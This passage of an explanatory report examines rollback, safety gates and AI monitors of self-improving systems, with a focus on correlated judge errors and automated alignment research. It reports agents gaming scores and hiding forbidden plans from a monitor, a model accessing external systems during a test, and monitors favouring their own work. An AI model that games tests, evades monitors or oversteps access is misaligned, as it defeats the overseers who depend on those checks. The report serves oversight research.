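If a bad update gets through, the developer can restore a saved checkpoint. Schmidhuber describes an earlier method, the *success-story algorithm*, that automates this. It checks from time to time whether the system has earned reward faster since each of its self-modifications, and undoes those that haven't helped. If the system earned 5 points an hour before a change and has earned 4 an hour since, the algorithm reverses the change. Because it counts all reward up to the present, the comparison includes the effects of later changes that the first one made possible.

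But the system is already using a change while the algorithm gathers this evidence. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't recover the resources spent in the meantime, as Wu and colleagues note, or withdraw code that an agent has published. The developer also has to choose a checkpoint from before the problem began. In the Hyperagents experiment, restoring any version that had inherited the instruction to skip a security check would have kept that instruction in place.

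Limiting what the system can change makes rollback easier. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a coding agent that can modify only a small add-on to its model and a scaffold with saved versions. The main model never changes, so the developer has only two small parts to restore. The drawback is that the gate can only select among behaviours the main model can already produce. On 52 programming tasks, the method raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another.

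### Gates at AI companies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers typically plan evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. A check just before public release comes too late to stop a model from helping to build its successor inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise from circumventing oversight.

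A company could require a safety case before training starts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case, an idea from safety-critical industries, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a training run, the developer would have to make this argument before the model exists. The developer could base it on precautions that work whatever the training produces, such as cutting off network access, and include points where training has to stop until new test results are in.

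A developer can hold back even its most important training, as OpenAI did in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. It also tightened network access and permissions across its research systems. It acted after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during a test, so the pause was a response to an incident, not a check required of every run. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

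Anthropic's 14-day wait, by contrast, applies to every new frontier model. If a company took ten weeks to develop each model and could do nothing useful while it waited, a 14-day wait would reduce its output from 5.2 models a year to 4.3. The proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would reduce it to between 2.3 and 2.8. The real loss would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models.

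Even a short wait is tempting to skip, because the delay sets back only the company that waits, while others also benefit if an accident is avoided, including competitors that didn't wait. A legal requirement would reduce this disadvantage. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. But a national law might not bind foreign competitors, and companies could still run the required checks carelessly.

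A developer can also weaken a gate, without skipping it, by restarting its error budget. Wu and colleagues warn that doing this without a separate justification breaks the original guarantee. If a developer starts a new 5% budget every 100 updates, the guaranteed limit on the total risk of a wrong acceptance rises from 5% to 50% after 1,000 updates.

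## Can the monitor be upgraded without losing its independence?

Even a gate that the system can't alter needs upgrading as the system improves. In Kenton and colleagues' maths experiment, a fixed judge became unreliable because the model it was judging kept learning. The obvious replacement is a newer model from the same family as the monitored system, since that is often the most capable model the developer has. But models trained on similar data by similar methods may miss the same problems, in which case a second check adds little.

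Suppose a system makes 100 faulty updates and each of two monitors misses 10 of them. If the misses are independent, only one fault gets past both. If both monitors miss the same 10, all 10 get through and the second monitor is useless. For cases in between, let p be each monitor's miss rate and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones:

share of faults that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

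With p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, both monitors miss 5.5% of faults.

Developers already use AI models to monitor the development of closely related models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for GPT‑5.3‑Codex. Codex also built tools that helped them compare the new model's behaviour with that of earlier models. The Codex team used early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex to debug its own training. OpenAI gives no figures for how many problems Codex found or missed.

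### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Models agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs from the same company agreed slightly more, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

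*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often models acting as judges make the same errors. Each judge picked the better of two answers, and the researchers compared its choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

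The table applies the formula to the measured correlations, assuming that each monitor misses 10% of faults.

| Pair of judges | Error correlation | Faults that both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 | 4.6% |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0% |

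Buying a monitor from a competitor would therefore have helped no more than using a second Gemini model to check the first. Shared difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain the correlation, which barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models found each question. They did not identify the cause.

Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help much either. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as n correlated ones:

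effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.56 between judges, three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to less than 1.8. On a set of safety-related questions, the three leading judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

The amount of overlap depends on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more encouraging. A panel of four models from different families was never unanimously wrong on 530 maths problems, and was unanimously wrong on six of 198 difficult science questions. Two of those six were grading mistakes, and in another, all four models gave an energy per mole when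 the expected answer was per gram.

Most of these tests used questions with known answers. Nobody knows whether the correlations are higher or lower for the judgements a monitor of a self-modifying system would have to make, such as whether a new memory will make an agent less safe.

### Do models go easy on their relatives?

A monitor may also overrate a system that resembles it. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, although Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested nine judges on 39 models and found that all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that favouritism can be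 hard to separate from a real difference in quality.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by keeping the action the same and changing only its presentation. In one experiment, models wrote code and then rated whether it was correct. When a model saw its code in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated working code from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99%. The AUROC fell to 92% when the model rated the code later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. In another experiment, monitors were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions if the conversation made the code look like their own work.

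Simply telling a monitor that it had written the code had little effect. A developer can therefore avoid much of this bias without changing the model, by giving the monitor each action in a new conversation. The monitor would still make the errors it makes when judging anyone's code.

### Automated researchers at Anthropic

Some AI agents now work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten problems in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

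Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the monitor approved the method, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

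The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

For example, raising a model's honesty score from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. Each problem had three to five tests, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed half the gap on one test and none on another would therefore score zero overall.

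The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten problems, and the top-ranked method for each also worked on a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas and submitted 30 for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, while six people's ideas closed 20% on average. However, Anthropic says the agents' method performed only 20% better than the best of those ideas.

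Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, AI finds promising methods and people refine them.

They also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to fix the same problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. This suggests that a weaker model can improve a stronger related model on faults people can already measure, but it doesn't show that the weaker model would recognise a new kind of fault.

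The researchers also had to check the agents for cheating. They used automated reviews of 1,601 attempts, in which Claude Opus 4.8 made the final judgement, and found 39 cases. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. Some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning.

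But the number of cases caught doesn't show how many were missed. If the reviews detected 90% of cases, there were about 43 in total, and if they detected half, there were 78. An agent and a monitor based on the same model might also both fail to recognise a particular shortcut as cheating.

### Should AI take over alignment research?

The case for going further is that people may not be able to keep up. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, considers automated alignment research crucial to keeping ever more capable systems safe. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, doesn't think the field is ready to align AI that is smarter than people. He is more hopeful about building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust to do it well. That model could then work on how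 to align the smarter AI.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Some research tasks have clear answers, such as proving a theorem, but others depend on judgement, such as deciding how much a test of honesty reveals about a future model. People may get the second kind wrong without realising it. Training an agent to produce work that reviewers approve of would remove only the errors they notice.

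Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the next model has a dangerous hidden goal. Ten AI-written papers then each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and there is still a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, the papers are worthless and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is therefore at least 5%, about 50 times the 0.1% estimate, even if every paper reported its own results correctly.

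Supporters can reply that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can correct a recurring mistake by changing the agents' instructions. Many small judgements also have little effect on the final conclusion. Chen and colleagues chose problems with established tests partly because these depend less on human judgement, and they accept that their results may not apply to research that is harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues respond that ordinary science often relies on later work to expose mistakes, whereas a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

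### People as the last check

Human reviewers help only if they can disagree with the AI when it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* tested this with 192 people, who answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. After writing down their own answers, they discussed the questions with GPT-3.5, a chatbot they knew was usually but not always right, and could change their answers.

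The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the chatbot's original answer every time. Each participant had one question that the chatbot had originally got wrong. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of those 192 cases, but in 20 of the 72 the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. They ended up wrong on almost a fifth of the questions that the chatbot had originally got right.

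People moved towards the chatbot's original answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. The half who had first read arguments for both possible answers shifted less and did better when the chatbot was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. In a second study, people became more confident in an AI system's answers, including wrong ones, after researching them online.

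The participants were not experts, and GPT-3.5 is an old model, so trained reviewers of a modern monitor might do better or worse. But a reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict is no longer an independent check, and writing down an answer beforehand did not prevent this problem in this study.

### Choosing a different monitor

A different company name is poor evidence that a model makes different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A developer would do better to measure the overlap in mistakes directly.

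Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a measure that doesn't require knowing which answers are right. It compares the compressed size C of two models' texts, x and y, with the size of both compressed together:

distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If each text compresses to 100 kilobytes and the two together compress to 150, the distance is 0.5. If the texts shared more patterns, the joint file and the distance would both be smaller. The researchers also used shuffled text to remove the effect of how often each model uses particular characters.

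Among 38 models, the most distant pairs shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the closest pairs. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no effect on their own. The relationship between distance and shared errors was modest, so a developer could use distance to shortlist monitors but not to guarantee that they were independent.

An older model could also provide a different view. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), AI judges tried to find the step where each of 60 failed agent runs went wrong. Two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with GPT-5.5 or the older o3, even though all four came from OpenAI. But GPT-5.5 and o3 often changed their answers when asked again, so some of the disagreement was random.

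A weaker monitor can be useful if its mistakes are different enough from the other monitor's. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading judges were wrong about 8% of the time and the small open-weight judges about 34%. The table shows how each pair would perform if the same error rates and correlations applied to detecting faults, and if an alarm from either monitor were enough to stop an update.

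| Monitors | Faults missed | Good updates wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One leading model | 8% | 8% |
| Two leading models | 4.8% | 11% |
| One leading and one small model | 3.6% | 38% |

The small model would catch more of what the leading model missed, but the developer would have to investigate many more false alarms. The false alarms could get worse as the monitored system improves. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they can't give credit for a right answer when their own answer is wrong.

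A developer could therefore upgrade the main monitor and keep running the old one as a reference. If the two started to disagree more often, someone could investigate whether the monitored system had changed or the new monitor had a blind spot. The studies of judges used fixed sets of examples, so they don't show how long an old monitor would stay useful.

### Planting faults

Comparing monitors with each other can't reveal a fault they all miss, but a developer can test for shared misses by planting known faults and counting how many each monitor catches. If a monitor catches 90 of 100, its true detection rate for that kind of fault is probably between about 82% and 95%. Running an old and a new monitor on the same planted faults also shows how many both miss.

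Khullar and colleagues planted comments in software projects that led models to write insecure code. They found that monitors were more likely to approve such code when it appeared to be their own, and that monitors often performed better on prepared examples than on actions they had just taken. A test that used only old or human-written faults could therefore make a monitor look more reliable than it is. A developer should include faults produced by the current system and repeat the test whenever the system or the monitor changes.

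Planting faults shows only how well a monitor detects the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a broader test for future work, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

Trusted examples could also help a developer decide how to combine several monitors. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples at a time to choose between a simple majority vote and methods that account for shared errors. On eight new datasets, their procedure chose the majority vote every time. The examples were useful for measuring overlap, but they have not yet led to a better way of voting on new tasks.

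### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can bring different people, methods and incentives. The clearest example so far is METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report, in which METR questioned the company's public account of its research speed.

However, an assessment as long as METR's would be too slow to repeat whenever a developer upgraded its monitor. An outside evaluator could instead keep its own secret collection of planted faults and test the monitor on them after every upgrade. If the evaluator used AI to write the faults or grade the results, it would also have to check whether that AI shared the monitor's blind spots.
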